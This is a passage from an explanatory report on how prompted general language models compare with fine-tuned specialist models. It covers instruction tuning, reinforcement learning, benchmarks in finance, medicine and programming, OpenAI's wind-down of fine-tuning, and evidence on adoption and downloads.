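FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. Those counts slightly overstate its performance, because the researchers used labelled development data to pick the best instruction for each test. Tuning on more groups of tasks helped, and tuning without written instructions worked much worse. Models with 8 billion weights or fewer got worse at new tasks after tuning, perhaps because the training tasks used up their capacity.

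### T0 did it with a much smaller model

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) got a different result for small models in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. Their model T0, the base for the T-Few specialists, has 11 billion weights. They excluded four types of task from its training: inference, working out what a pronoun refers to, completing sentences, and distinguishing the senses of a word. They also excluded every dataset from the GPT-3 paper.

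T0 matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets with about a sixteenth of the weights. Its scores were medians over all the wordings tried, so the researchers hadn't picked favourable ones. A version with 3 billion weights also improved. Sanh and colleagues suggested that small models gained here but not in the FLAN study because T0 came from T5, which reads its input in both directions, and because T0's instructions were more varied. The instructions varied more because 36 contributors had written them and the project encouraged creative wording. Neither study tested these explanations directly.

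The varied wording may also have made T0 more reliable. When the researchers gave GPT-3 ten phrasings of the inference test RTE, it did little better than guessing with nine of them. A company that wrote its own prompt in 2021 could easily have got much worse results than the published scores.

Instruction tuning does little for tasks like HellaSwag and Winogrande, which are already written as sentences to finish and so need no instructions. Both tuned models scored below GPT-3 on these tasks, and T0's median on HellaSwag rose from 34% to 58% when the researchers deleted the instructions from the prompts.

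### InstructGPT and what customers wanted

The FLAN and T0 researchers measured progress on the kind of test already used for task-specific models. OpenAI had paying customers by then and could see what they asked for. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of requests. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%, and those tasks have no single right answer to put in a labelled dataset.

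They trained InstructGPT from GPT-3 in three steps, with the help of 40 contractors:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these.
2. The model produced several answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicted the rankings:

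P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

3. The model wrote answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. This is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts instead of copying examples.

The contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included solved examples. Other contractors, who hadn't produced any of the training data, had similar preferences.

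The researchers also fine-tuned the full-sized GPT-3 on the academic tests in the FLAN and T0 datasets, but this did not prepare it very well for customers' prompts. The two resulting models did about as well on those prompts as GPT-3 with a well-chosen few-shot prompt, and the contractors preferred InstructGPT to each of them nearly four times out of five.

InstructGPT was more useful to customers than GPT-3, but it did worse on DROP, SQuAD 2.0 and translation, even after the researchers mixed ordinary pre-training text into the last stage of training to limit the damage. On those tests, the gap with specialist models widened. Being more useful to customers therefore doesn't mean that a small InstructGPT was more capable than GPT-3 or had caught up with specialists.

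### "Zero-shot" came to mean something else

Instruction tuning used the specialist models' training sets to train general models. Wei and colleagues noted that labelled data, which one might expect mainly to improve specialist models, also helped a general model with tasks it hadn't been trained on. A model tested with no solved examples in its prompt can now have been trained on thousands of them.

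Sanh and colleagues trained two further versions of T0 on more datasets. T0+ added the datasets used to test GPT-3, and T0++ added most of SuperGLUE, including the word-meaning task WiC.

| Trial | Solved examples in the prompt | Related labelled data in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 on ANLI, zero-shot | None | None |
| T0 on WiC | None | Other types of task only |
| T0++ on WiC | None | WiC's own training set |
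| GPT-3 on DROP, "zero-shot" | Other questions on the same passage | None |

The last row concerns GPT-3's "zero-shot" prompts for DROP and SQuAD 2.0. Wei and colleagues learned by email from the GPT-3 researchers that these prompts had contained solved questions about the same passage. GPT-3's true zero-shot scores on those two tests may therefore have been lower than the published ones.

Even without fine-tuning, GPT-3 may have been trained on what amounts to labelled data for a trivia test, because many websites list trivia questions with their answers. Sanh and colleagues suspected that such pages explain much of what large models can do zero-shot.

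A later zero-shot score therefore shows what a user, such as the online shop, can get without supplying examples. It shows how the model handles an unfamiliar task only if the developer discloses the training data, as the FLAN and T0 teams did. When a general model catches up with a specialist on a familiar public test, both may have trained on the same labels.

### Reasoning, rewards, longer prompts and tools

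Instruction tuning did little to fix the arithmetic problem. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model that has to answer at once can't work through a long calculation. In *step-by-step* or chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes down intermediate results and uses them in later steps. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* using FinQA, which asks for calculations from financial reports. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 68.8% to 78.0%, and that of ChatGPT, an earlier model, rose from 48.6% to 63.9%. A fine-tuned specialist scored 68.9%. Writing out the steps therefore took GPT-4 from level with the specialist to nine points ahead, with no change to its weights.

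Prompting for steps doesn't ensure that the steps are any good. Reinforcement learning can improve them when a computer can check the final answer, as it can for a sum or a program. The model attempts a problem many times, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. In a common version called GRPO, each attempt counts relative to its group:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

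If 4 of 16 attempts at a problem succeed and each success earns 1 point, the average score is 0.25. An attempt's advantage is its score minus that average, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the method works best on problems the model can solve only some of the time. Nobody has to write out solutions for the model to learn from, so specialists lose the benefit of having human-labelled examples.

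OpenAI's first large model trained to reason this way was o1, from 2024. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings on Codeforces, a programming contest site that rates entrants by their results against each other. GPT-4o, which didn't have this training, was rated 808, higher than 11% of competitors. An early version of o1 was rated 1258, and the finished version was rated 1673, higher than 89%.

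Reinforcement learning doesn't always account for most of the improvement. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) trained a small NVIDIA model on programming problems. Training it to copy a stronger model's worked solutions raised its score on one contest from 21.7% to 46.7%, and reinforcement learning then added only 1.8 points. Reinforcement learning without the worked solutions reached 24.9%.

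Later models could also handle more text at once than GPT-3, which was limited to 2,048 tokens. Li and colleagues needed a version of ChatGPT with about eight times that limit to fit solved FinQA examples into the prompt. Reasoning also uses tokens. In programming tests by Ficek and colleagues, GLM-5.2, a general model from 2026, wrote about 86,000 tokens per solution, some 42 times GPT-3's limit.

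Tools can do work that a model does unreliably on its own. A program can do exact arithmetic, and a search tool can supply documents, which GPT-3 lacked when it lost to RAG on factual questions. El-Kishky and colleagues report that for some problems o3, the successor to o1, checked its fast program by also writing a slow but simple one and comparing their outputs on small cases.

### Finance: BloombergGPT against GPT-4

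BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights from 2023, was trained on a mixture of financial and general text. It is a different sort of specialist from a fine-tuned BERT, since it covers a whole field and takes its tasks from a prompt. Li and colleagues compared published scores for BloombergGPT with their own results for GPT-4 and with models trained for each task:

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Model trained for the task |
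|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of financial news sentences | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Tone of financial news and posts on a given aspect | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| What a headline reports about commodity prices | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Chains of questions about financial reports | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

The last row shows accuracy, and the rest show F1. The prompts contained 5 or 20 solved examples, except in the last row, where they contained none.

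GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks, but this is weak evidence against training on financial text because GPT-4 was a stronger model in general. Li and colleagues thought its larger size might explain the result, though OpenAI hasn't published that size. BLOOM, a general model with 176 billion weights, is a better comparison. BloombergGPT scored higher on all five tasks with less than a third of the weights, although it led by only one point on the first. Financial training seems to have helped, but by less than the difference between GPT-4 and earlier models.

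The models trained for a single task did better against the general models than BloombergGPT did. They clearly won on headlines and names, and on a separate test of relations between entities, where they scored 56.3 against 46.9. A conditional random field, a much older and simpler statistical method, was best at finding names. It scored 82.7 after training on agreements similar to those in the test, but only 17.2 after training on general text, which was below GPT-4's score with no examples. The name-finding test had only 98 items, so small differences on it mean little.

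### Medicine: Med-PaLM 2 against a better prompt

Google made Med-PaLM 2 by fine-tuning its general model PaLM 2 for medical questions. In 2023 the fine-tuned model scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 81.4% when given five solved examples and trailed Med-PaLM 2 on seven of nine medical tests.

Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, then improved GPT-4's prompt without touching its weights. Their method, Medprompt, has three parts:

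- For each exam question, it finds the five most similar questions in the training set and puts them in the prompt with their answers.
- GPT-4 writes the reasoning for those examples in advance. The method discards any example where the reasoning leads to the wrong answer.
- GPT-4 answers the exam question five times with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

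This raised GPT-4's MedQA score to 90.2%, with an error rate 27% lower than Med-PaLM 2's. GPT-4 now led on eight of the nine tests and tied on the other. One of those leads, on questions about research abstracts, was a single answer out of 500, or 0.2 points. To check that they hadn't fitted the method to the tests, the researchers kept a fifth of each dataset hidden until the end. GPT-4 did slightly better on the hidden questions (91.3%) than on the rest (90.6%).

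Reasoning added the most, 3.4 points, while the similar examples and the shuffled options each added about 2.2. In a separate trial with five fixed examples, GPT-4 scored 83.8% when medical experts wrote the reasoning and 86.9% when it wrote its own. The higher score was level with Med-PaLM 2's, without any search for similar questions.

Medprompt isn't zero-shot, because it needs the labelled MedQA training set, the sort of data a developer would use for fine-tuning. Its results show that a strong general model can use those labels through its prompt instead of its weights, but nobody fine-tuned GPT-4 for comparison, so they don't show that fine-tuning is useless. Med-PaLM 2's method used up to 44 calls per question, against Medprompt's five, so it didn't lack computation at test time. GPT-4 may simply have been a better base model than PaLM 2. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), a follow-up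 study of run-time strategies, also credits larger and newer general models with making special medical pre-training unnecessary for such exams. Exam scores are a narrow measure, and Nori and colleagues warned against reading them as evidence of how well a model would do in a clinic.

### Mathematics: from formal proofs to ordinary language

Google DeepMind attempted the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with two specialised systems. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

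A year later, an advanced version of the company's general Gemini model scored 35 points on the 2025 problems, enough for gold. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in English within the contest's time limit of 4.5 hours per session. The change in method matters more than the seven extra points, because the problems were different. Gemini was also newer, and DeepMind had prepared it for the contest with extra training on mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions, and some general advice on Olympiad problems.

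### Programming: the specialist loses, then returns

OpenAI's models provide a cleaner comparison, because the specialist and the generalist were developed from the same earlier model. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, the company trained o1 further on hard programming problems. The resulting model, o1-ioi, also used a hand-built procedure to choose its answers. It generated 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike on test inputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem.

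El-Kishky and colleagues give these results:

| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score, 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | – |
| o1-ioi, full procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

A gold medal required about 360 points out of 600. o3 passed that mark with a much simpler procedure. It wrote 1,024 programs per problem, and the researchers submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. They ran this test after the contest, but o3's training data ended before it began.

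The first three rows favour specialising, since it raised the same base model's rating by 541 points. In the last row, a newer model, o3, overtakes the specialist. o3 had much more training computation than o1, much of it reinforcement learning, so generality wasn't the only difference. El-Kishky and colleagues concluded that more training had replaced the hand-built procedure, because o3 had learned to test its own programs.

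Hand-built procedures were used again in 2026, when Ficek and colleagues specialised two NVIDIA models on 22,000 programming problems, with solutions generated by stronger general models. On the IOI 2025 problems, with one attempt at each, the smaller model's score rose from 21.7% to 48.5% of the available points. The unspecialised larger model, which has 18 times as many weights, scored 45.5%, but it stayed slightly ahead on two other programming tests.

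The larger model gained less from specialising. It reached 50.7%, or 59.4% when the solutions came from GLM-5.2. But GLM-5.2 itself scored 66.0%, so the general teacher model still outperformed its specialised student.

The specialised system made up for this with many attempts. In each round it wrote 200 programs per problem, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used the scores to guide the next round. Five rounds raised the larger model's IOI 2025 score to 502 points, from 304 for a single attempt. For IOI 2026, the researchers expanded the last round to 1,000 programs and ran the model at lower numerical precision. The lower precision cut its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% but made it 3.7 times as fast, and the speed mattered more than the lost accuracy when the system could try so many programs.

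The system scored 535.4 out of 600 at IOI 2026, during the contest and under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students. The human winner, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27, according to *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (People's Daily, 2026). The run was unofficial, and the organisers didn't supervise it. The system also used up to 760 advanced processors, so the contest wasn't equal in computation. In five later runs with the standard procedure, it averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the changes made for the live contest may have added little.

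Here a specialist model beat people, but Ficek and colleagues didn't run GLM-5.2 through the same five rounds with the same hardware. GLM-5.2 scored higher than the specialist on single attempts, which suggests it might have done at least as well.

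## Did users adopt general models despite the gap or after it narrowed?

The answer depends on what counts as adoption. Researchers were fine-tuning general models before GPT-3, and those models held the records, so adopting them did not mean accepting worse performance. Developers started building products on prompted models in 2020, while the gap was still wide. The evidence that general models replaced task-specific models already in use is later and much weaker.

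| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | BERT becomes the usual starting point for language research |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper |
| June 2020 | OpenAI lets selected developers use GPT-3 in a free private trial |
| March 2021 | OpenAI counts more than 300 applications that use GPT-3 |
| August 2021 | Stanford researchers introduce the term "foundation model" |
| November 2021 | OpenAI drops its waiting list |
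| December 2021 | OpenAI lets all its GPT-3 customers fine-tune the model |
| November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, which beats fine-tuned rivals on several tests |
| May 2026 | OpenAI begins to close its fine-tuning service |

### A base for specialists

The first kind of adoption was almost complete by 2021, when the Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* came out. In it, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues put the turning point at 2019, when using BERT became the norm. By 2021, they wrote, researchers were adapting almost all of the best language systems from a few models such as BERT, RoBERTa, BART and T5. Google Search, which had 4 billion users, relied on BERT as one of its signals.

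The report called these models "foundation" models because they are unfinished and serve as the base for many task-specific models. In this original sense, foundation models and task-specific models spread together. The report also warned that any flaw in a popular base model would carry over into everything built on it.

People still use general models this way. By August 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, and Constellation Research quotes the site's report that 180 to 210 more appeared each day. Not all of these are new specialists. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), 28,531 Qwen repositories are conversions to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers.

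### Products built on prompts

On 11 June 2020, OpenAI opened its API, a service that lets a customer's software send text to a model on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI (2020) described it as a general "text in, text out" interface for almost any task in English, and named Algolia, Quizlet and Reddit among the companies trying it. OpenAI offered access instead of releasing the models partly because most companies couldn't afford to run such large models.

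Nine months after OpenAI launched its API, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, tens of thousands of developers were building on the service, and GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). GPT-3's test scores hadn't changed since the paper, so developers adopted it despite the gap.

Many of those developers had no conventional background in AI or software engineering. They would have struggled to fine-tune a BERT model, so they were probably not choosing between that and a prompt. Being able to make a product at all mattered more to them than a 7-point deficit on a reading test.

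The early counts have two weaknesses as evidence about prompting. OpenAI kept a waiting list and had to approve each application before it could launch, so the numbers partly reflect how many it let through. OpenAI also let some customers train the model on their own examples from the start, and the totals don't separate those customers from the ones who only wrote prompts.

Algolia, a search software company and early GPT-3 customer, compared GPT-3 with BERT. It tested GPT-3 on 2.1 million news articles and reported precision of at least 91%, with GPT-3 answering complex questions correctly four times as often as BERT. This seems to reverse the benchmark results, but it comes from a promotional post with no details of how Algolia had trained BERT. If Algolia had few labelled questions for training BERT, the result shows how the two models compare when labels are scarce, as they often are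 for a new product.

By then OpenAI also had a way to use a customer's labels without fine-tuning. Its classification tool found the labelled examples closest to each new message and put them in the prompt. OpenAI said this often matched the best fine-tuned models. Medprompt, the method that raised GPT-4's scores above those of Google's medical model in 2023, used the same idea.

### Writing, chatting and other jobs without a specialist

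Much of the early use was for jobs that had no specialist to beat. Ouyang and colleagues, who built InstructGPT, sorted a large sample of prompts from OpenAI's customers by purpose:

| Purpose | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Generating text | 45.6% |
| Answering open questions | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarising | 4.2% |
| Classifying | 3.5% |
| Answering questions about a supplied text | 2.6% |
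| Extracting information | 1.9% |
| Other | 3.5% |

Generating text, brainstorming and chat make up 65%. Classifying, extracting and answering questions about a supplied text make up 8%, and these are the jobs for which a developer would most naturally have fine-tuned BERT. People who wanted a short story or a list of ideas had no record-holding model to use instead, so they could infer little about GPT-3's usefulness from its lower scores on standard tests.

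These shares reflect people experimenting more than finished products. The prompts came from the Playground, a web page for trying out the models, and the researchers left out traffic from customers' live software. If the online shop had sent GPT-3 a thousand customer messages a day to sort, none of them would have been in the sample. The researchers also removed near-duplicates and kept at most 200 prompts per user. The first people on the waiting list were OpenAI employees, so the early users weren't a cross-section of businesses.

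The demonstrations that made GPT-3 famous were of the same kind. *Generation Text*, a news item about the first testers, describes business memos, blog posts, tweets and computer code. People tend to share their most impressive results, so they are unlikely to share routine ones such as a correctly sorted complaint.

### The customers who fine-tuned anyway

AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a fine-tuned GPT-3, was one of the best-known early products. AI Dungeon's *Dragon Model Upgrade* describes several weeks of work with OpenAI, which included fine-tuning on the game's own data and comparing versions on players. The game's developer offered the new model to paying users. The game attracted more than 1.5 million users in all, according to Lee's *‘AI Dungeon’ Creator Nick Walton Uses AI to Generate Infinite Gaming Storylines*.

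Many people formed their opinion of GPT-3 by playing AI Dungeon. In August 2020 the game's creator, posting as nickwalton00 (2020), warned that it was a poor test of GPT-3's general abilities. The model had been fine-tuned on text adventures and received only about the last 1,000 tokens of the story, and the game blocked certain tokens. When a player wrote a custom opening, the older GPT-2 generated the first reply, to stop people from using the game as a back door to OpenAI's service. One person replied that they were seeing more GPT-3 demonstrations from AI Dungeon than from the official API.

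Other businesses wanted the same option. In December 2021 OpenAI opened fine-tuning to all API customers, and OpenAI's *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021) gives some results:

- Keeper Tax, which finds tax deductions in customers' transactions, added about 500 new examples a week and raised its accuracy from 85% to 93%.
- Viable, which summarises customer feedback, went from 66% to 90%.
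- An unnamed customer went from 83% correct outputs to 95%.

OpenAI chose these success stories and didn't explain how the companies measured accuracy, but the stories still show that the gap mattered to paying customers. OpenAI's Rachel Lim told AIwire (2021) that, for some users, the difference between 85% and 95% accuracy determined whether anyone would pay for the product.

OpenAI had already listed Viable as a GPT-3 application in March 2021. If the 66% figure describes Viable's earlier prompted version, the company released a product that got about a third of its summaries wrong and fixed it later. One of nostalgebraist's readers had predicted that order in 2020.

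### ChatGPT came before the wins over specialists

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free chat website, using a model trained much like InstructGPT. Users no longer needed a developer to build a product around the model, because they could type a request and correct the answer in their next message.

General models still trailed specialists on many tests when ChatGPT became popular. Li and colleagues tested ChatGPT on calculations from financial reports in 2023, and it did worse than a fine-tuned specialist even when it wrote out its steps. GPT-4's better results didn't arrive until March 2023. A smaller gap therefore can't explain why so many people started using general models, though it may explain why businesses later trusted them with jobs such as sorting and extraction.

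Someone who asked ChatGPT to improve a job application was choosing between using its draft, getting a friend's help and working alone, and wasn't considering a fine-tuned specialist model.

### OpenAI stops selling fine-tuning

The clearest sign that prompting was displacing fine-tuning came in 2026 from OpenAI, which had sold both. OpenAI launched a self-serve fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* reports that thousands of organisations trained hundreds of thousands of models with it. In August 2024 OpenAI extended fine-tuning to GPT-4o, calling it one of the features developers had requested most. *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) reports that a fine-tuned version led BIRD-SQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, with 71.83%.

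Less than two years later, the company began to close the service in stages. OpenAI gives this timetable:

| Date | Who can no longer start a fine-tuning job |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | All remaining customers |

Existing fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI shuts down the models they are based on. For many customers, that will be on 14 January 2027, when OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" version of each. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 in the first days of January will have little more than a week to use the result, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity.

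In *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, a trade report, Sawers (2026) quotes OpenAI's email to developers giving its reasons for ending self-serve fine-tuning. The email said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, and that prompting is "now cheaper and faster". On OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* quotes the part of the email with the final date and the terms for existing models. The forum posts don't include the explanation, but a developer in another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, refers to GPT-5.5 being good at following instructions, which fits Sawers's quotation.

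The explanation is plausible for tasks where fine-tuning mainly taught a model the right format. When GPT-3 needed examples to learn what sort of output a user wanted, training on those examples was an obvious fix. A model that can follow a written description of the format has less need for that training. *When to Fine-Tune and When Not To*, a newsletter for AI developers, similarly says that many teams that fine-tune could probably get good results from a longer prompt or a few examples.

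The claim that general models are cheaper is harder to accept as a general rule. OpenAI's developer guide *Model optimization* lists lower costs as a reason to fine-tune, because a fine-tuned model needs fewer instructions and examples in each prompt, and a small one can do a single job at a lower price than a large one. As the break-even calculation showed, the cheaper choice depends on the number of calls and the cost of mistakes. One developer on the forum also complained that OpenAI's prices for new models had risen sharply in 2026.

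Some developers suspected other motives. One thought OpenAI wanted to save money, and another guessed that it was short of processors. Neither offered evidence, though a provider does need less hardware when all its customers share one model. According to the same discussion, customers could fine-tune only versions of GPT-4.1 on labelled examples, and could train o4-mini with reinforcement learning. If so, anyone considering fine-tuning in 2026 had to choose between fine-tuning an older model and prompting a newer one, and OpenAI may itself have caused some of the fall in demand.

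In *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness*, Breunig (2026) suggests that the large developers are focusing on a few uses, such as programming, and training their models to work with their own harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools and instructions. In this view, the models are becoming less general even as their developers offer customers fewer ways to adapt them.

Sawers also cites Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems. Voss argues that the market has split. A small group of companies with specialist staff and their own processors, such as the makers of the programming tools Cursor and Devin, train models more than ever, while most others improve their prompts, tools and tests without changing the model's weights. If Voss is right, OpenAI's decision reflects the average customer much more than the companies with the most to gain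 from a specialist model.

Some users don't think prompting is a good enough substitute for fine-tuning. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a developer who creates fictional characters with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 reports that a prompt and retrieved documents can't keep a personality consistent. Such customers can use other providers. As of May 2026, according to Sawers, Google still offered managed fine-tuning of Gemini through Vertex AI, and Amazon did so for Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. Anyone with the hardware can also download an open-weight model and fine-tune it using methods such as LoRA.

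### Have general models replaced specialists?

Wiedemer and colleagues state in a 2025 paper on machine vision, as background to their experiments on video, that large language models "replaced task-specific NLP models" and that prompting replaced "task-specific training or adaptation". This fairly describes how most people now start a new language project. But OpenAI's customers were still fine-tuning models in 2026, so prompting had not completely replaced task-specific training.

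Download figures suggest that older and smaller models remain in wide use. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025) covers publishers responsible for 80% of all downloads from the site. Text encoders such as BERT, which turn text into numbers that software can use to classify or search it, made up more than 45% of those publishers' downloads, while decoders, the GPT-style models that write text, made up 9.5%. BERT, then seven years old, accounted for 64% of downloads of Google's models.

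Later download data support the same conclusion. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* examined the 3,000 most-downloaded models over the 30 days to 9 July 2026. Text-generation models accounted for 17.6% of the downloads and only one of the top ten models. Three groups of models used mainly for search and for comparing texts together accounted for 28.4%. The most downloaded model, a small one called all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 255 million downloads.

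Text generation has a larger share in Friedman's figures than decoders have in the earlier ones, which may mean that general models are catching up. The difference could also come from the samples, since one covers a single month and the other covers all downloads up to October 2025. New general models do have many users. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) found that people downloaded the smaller Qwen2.5 models more than 750 million times in 2025.

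Many of the encoders in these figures aren't the kind of task-specific model this report compares with general models. BERT is itself a general model until someone fine-tunes it. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can find similar sentences, and developers often use such models to find documents for a general model to read. When they do, wider use of general models increases downloads of these small encoders.

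Better evidence comes from popular models that do work a general model could also do. The 50 most-downloaded publishers include Cardiff NLP, known for sentiment classifiers, and Helsinki-NLP, known for dedicated translation models. People still download these models in large numbers, years after general models learned to do both jobs from a prompt.

But download counts don't show how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, so an automated test that fetches a model every hour adds hundreds of downloads a month, while a company that downloads a model once and uses it a billion times adds one. Totals also vary widely with the counting method. *Economies of Open Intelligence* counts 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025, while the article on the 50 publishers gives 45 billion for the whole site a few weeks later.

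Hugging Face's figures leave out every request to GPT, Claude or Gemini through an API, which is how many businesses use general models. They also leave out specialist models that businesses such as banks and online shops trained on their own data and never published. OpenAI's customer counts leave out people who run small models on their own machines. These figures therefore cannot show what share of the language systems in use are specialists, or how many companies have replaced one with a prompted general model.

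## Where do task-specific language models still do better?

In 2026, small models fine-tuned for a single task still beat prompted general models at sorting text into fixed categories and extracting specified information from it. Much of their lead comes from learning how the people who labeled their training data apply the labels, and it can disappear when the models are tested on labels from another source.

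### Attacks, relations and merchants

Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, compared nine models on the Global Terrorism Database, which sorts attacks into nine types such as bombing, kidnapping and hijacking. Three of the models had been fine-tuned on earlier incidents, and the other six worked from a prompt. These are the results on 2,000 incidents from 2017 onwards:

| Model | Method | Accuracy |
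|---|---|---|
| ConfliBERT, 110 million weights | Pre-trained on text about conflict, then fine-tuned | 79.7% |
| Confli-mBERT, a newer relative of BERT | Fine-tuned | 75.8% |
| ConflLlama, 8 billion weights | Fine-tuned | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Prompted | 65.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Prompted | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Prompted | 56.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion weights | Prompted | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Prompted | 31.3% |
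| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | Prompted | 31.1% |

An attack can belong to several types, and an answer counted as correct only if it got all of them right. The weakest fine-tuned model beat the best prompted one by 7 points. DeepSeek V3.2 has roughly 6,200 times as many weights as ConfliBERT and scored 23 points lower.

The task-specific models did much worse on rare types of attack. Confli-mBERT was trained on about 170,000 incidents, but only 613 were hijackings. On the full test set of about 38,000 incidents, its F1 was 0.95 for bombings and 0.37 for hijackings. ConfliBERT, which had extra pre-training on conflict text, reached 0.70 for hijackings. Several hundred labelled examples may therefore not be enough for a rare category, even when the model has plenty for the others.

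The gap is wider in relation extraction. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* gave each model a sentence with two marked names and a list of possible relations, such as a person's employer or place of birth. Its best tuned model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged 0.844 F1 over seven datasets of news, web and encyclopedia text. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.693 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.662.

The tuned model had a slight advantage in that comparison because each of its prompts included two solved examples, while the general models had none. A version of the same Llama trained and tested without examples still averaged 0.821 and beat both general models on all seven datasets. RoBERTa, which has only 125 million weights, averaged 0.826 after fine-tuning on each dataset separately. Training on the task evidently mattered more than using a large or recent model.

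The third task, from Mastercard, is to split the cryptic text on a card statement into ten fields, such as the merchant's name, street and phone number. In "SQ* WAL-MART #1234", for example, "SQ*" is the payment company and the rest is the merchant's name, including the store number. Huang, Drietomský and colleagues (2026), in *How Small Can You Go?*, trained models on 6,125 examples labelled by experts. Fine-tuning raised the F1 score of a Qwen 3.5 model with 4 billion weights from 75.8% to 96.6%, and the share of records with all ten fields right from 47% to 92%.

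This study also has a feature that was missing from most of the evidence on scale, because it prompted and fine-tuned several sizes of one model family on the same task:

| Qwen 3.5 model | F1, prompted | F1, fine-tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion weights | 27 | 95 | 68 |
| 2 billion weights | 55 | 95 | 40 |
| 4 billion weights | 76 | 97 | 21 |

The gap shrank quickly as the models grew, because the fine-tuned scores were already close to the maximum. In the film-review experiment with GPT-2, it had stayed flat. But Huang and colleagues tested no model with more than 8 billion weights, so their results don't show how far a leading general model would trail on this task. They also picked each model's best training checkpoint by its test score, which inflates the fine-tuned models' scores a little, though hardly by 21 points.

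### A sensible answer can still be wrong

All these tests use a fixed list of labels, which annotators apply in a particular way. A short prompt conveys the list but usually not how the annotators apply it.

Suppose a customer writes to the online shop: "My parcel came two weeks late and the mug was broken. Can I have my money back?" The shop's topics include "late delivery", "damaged goods" and "refunds". A general model answers "late delivery", the first problem the customer mentions. The correct label is "refunds", because the shop's staff have always filed such messages by what the customer wants done. That rule isn't in the prompt, and perhaps nobody ever wrote it down, but a specialist model learns it from hundreds of old messages that staff have filed.

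One such habit can produce a large gap. Say 800 of 1,000 test messages raise a single issue and 200 raise several. Both models sort 95% of the simple messages correctly. On the others, the specialist gets 90% right and the generalist 40%:

specialist: (760 + 180) / 1,000 = 94%

generalist: (760 + 80) / 1,000 = 84%

The generalist trails by 10 points although it understands ordinary messages just as well.

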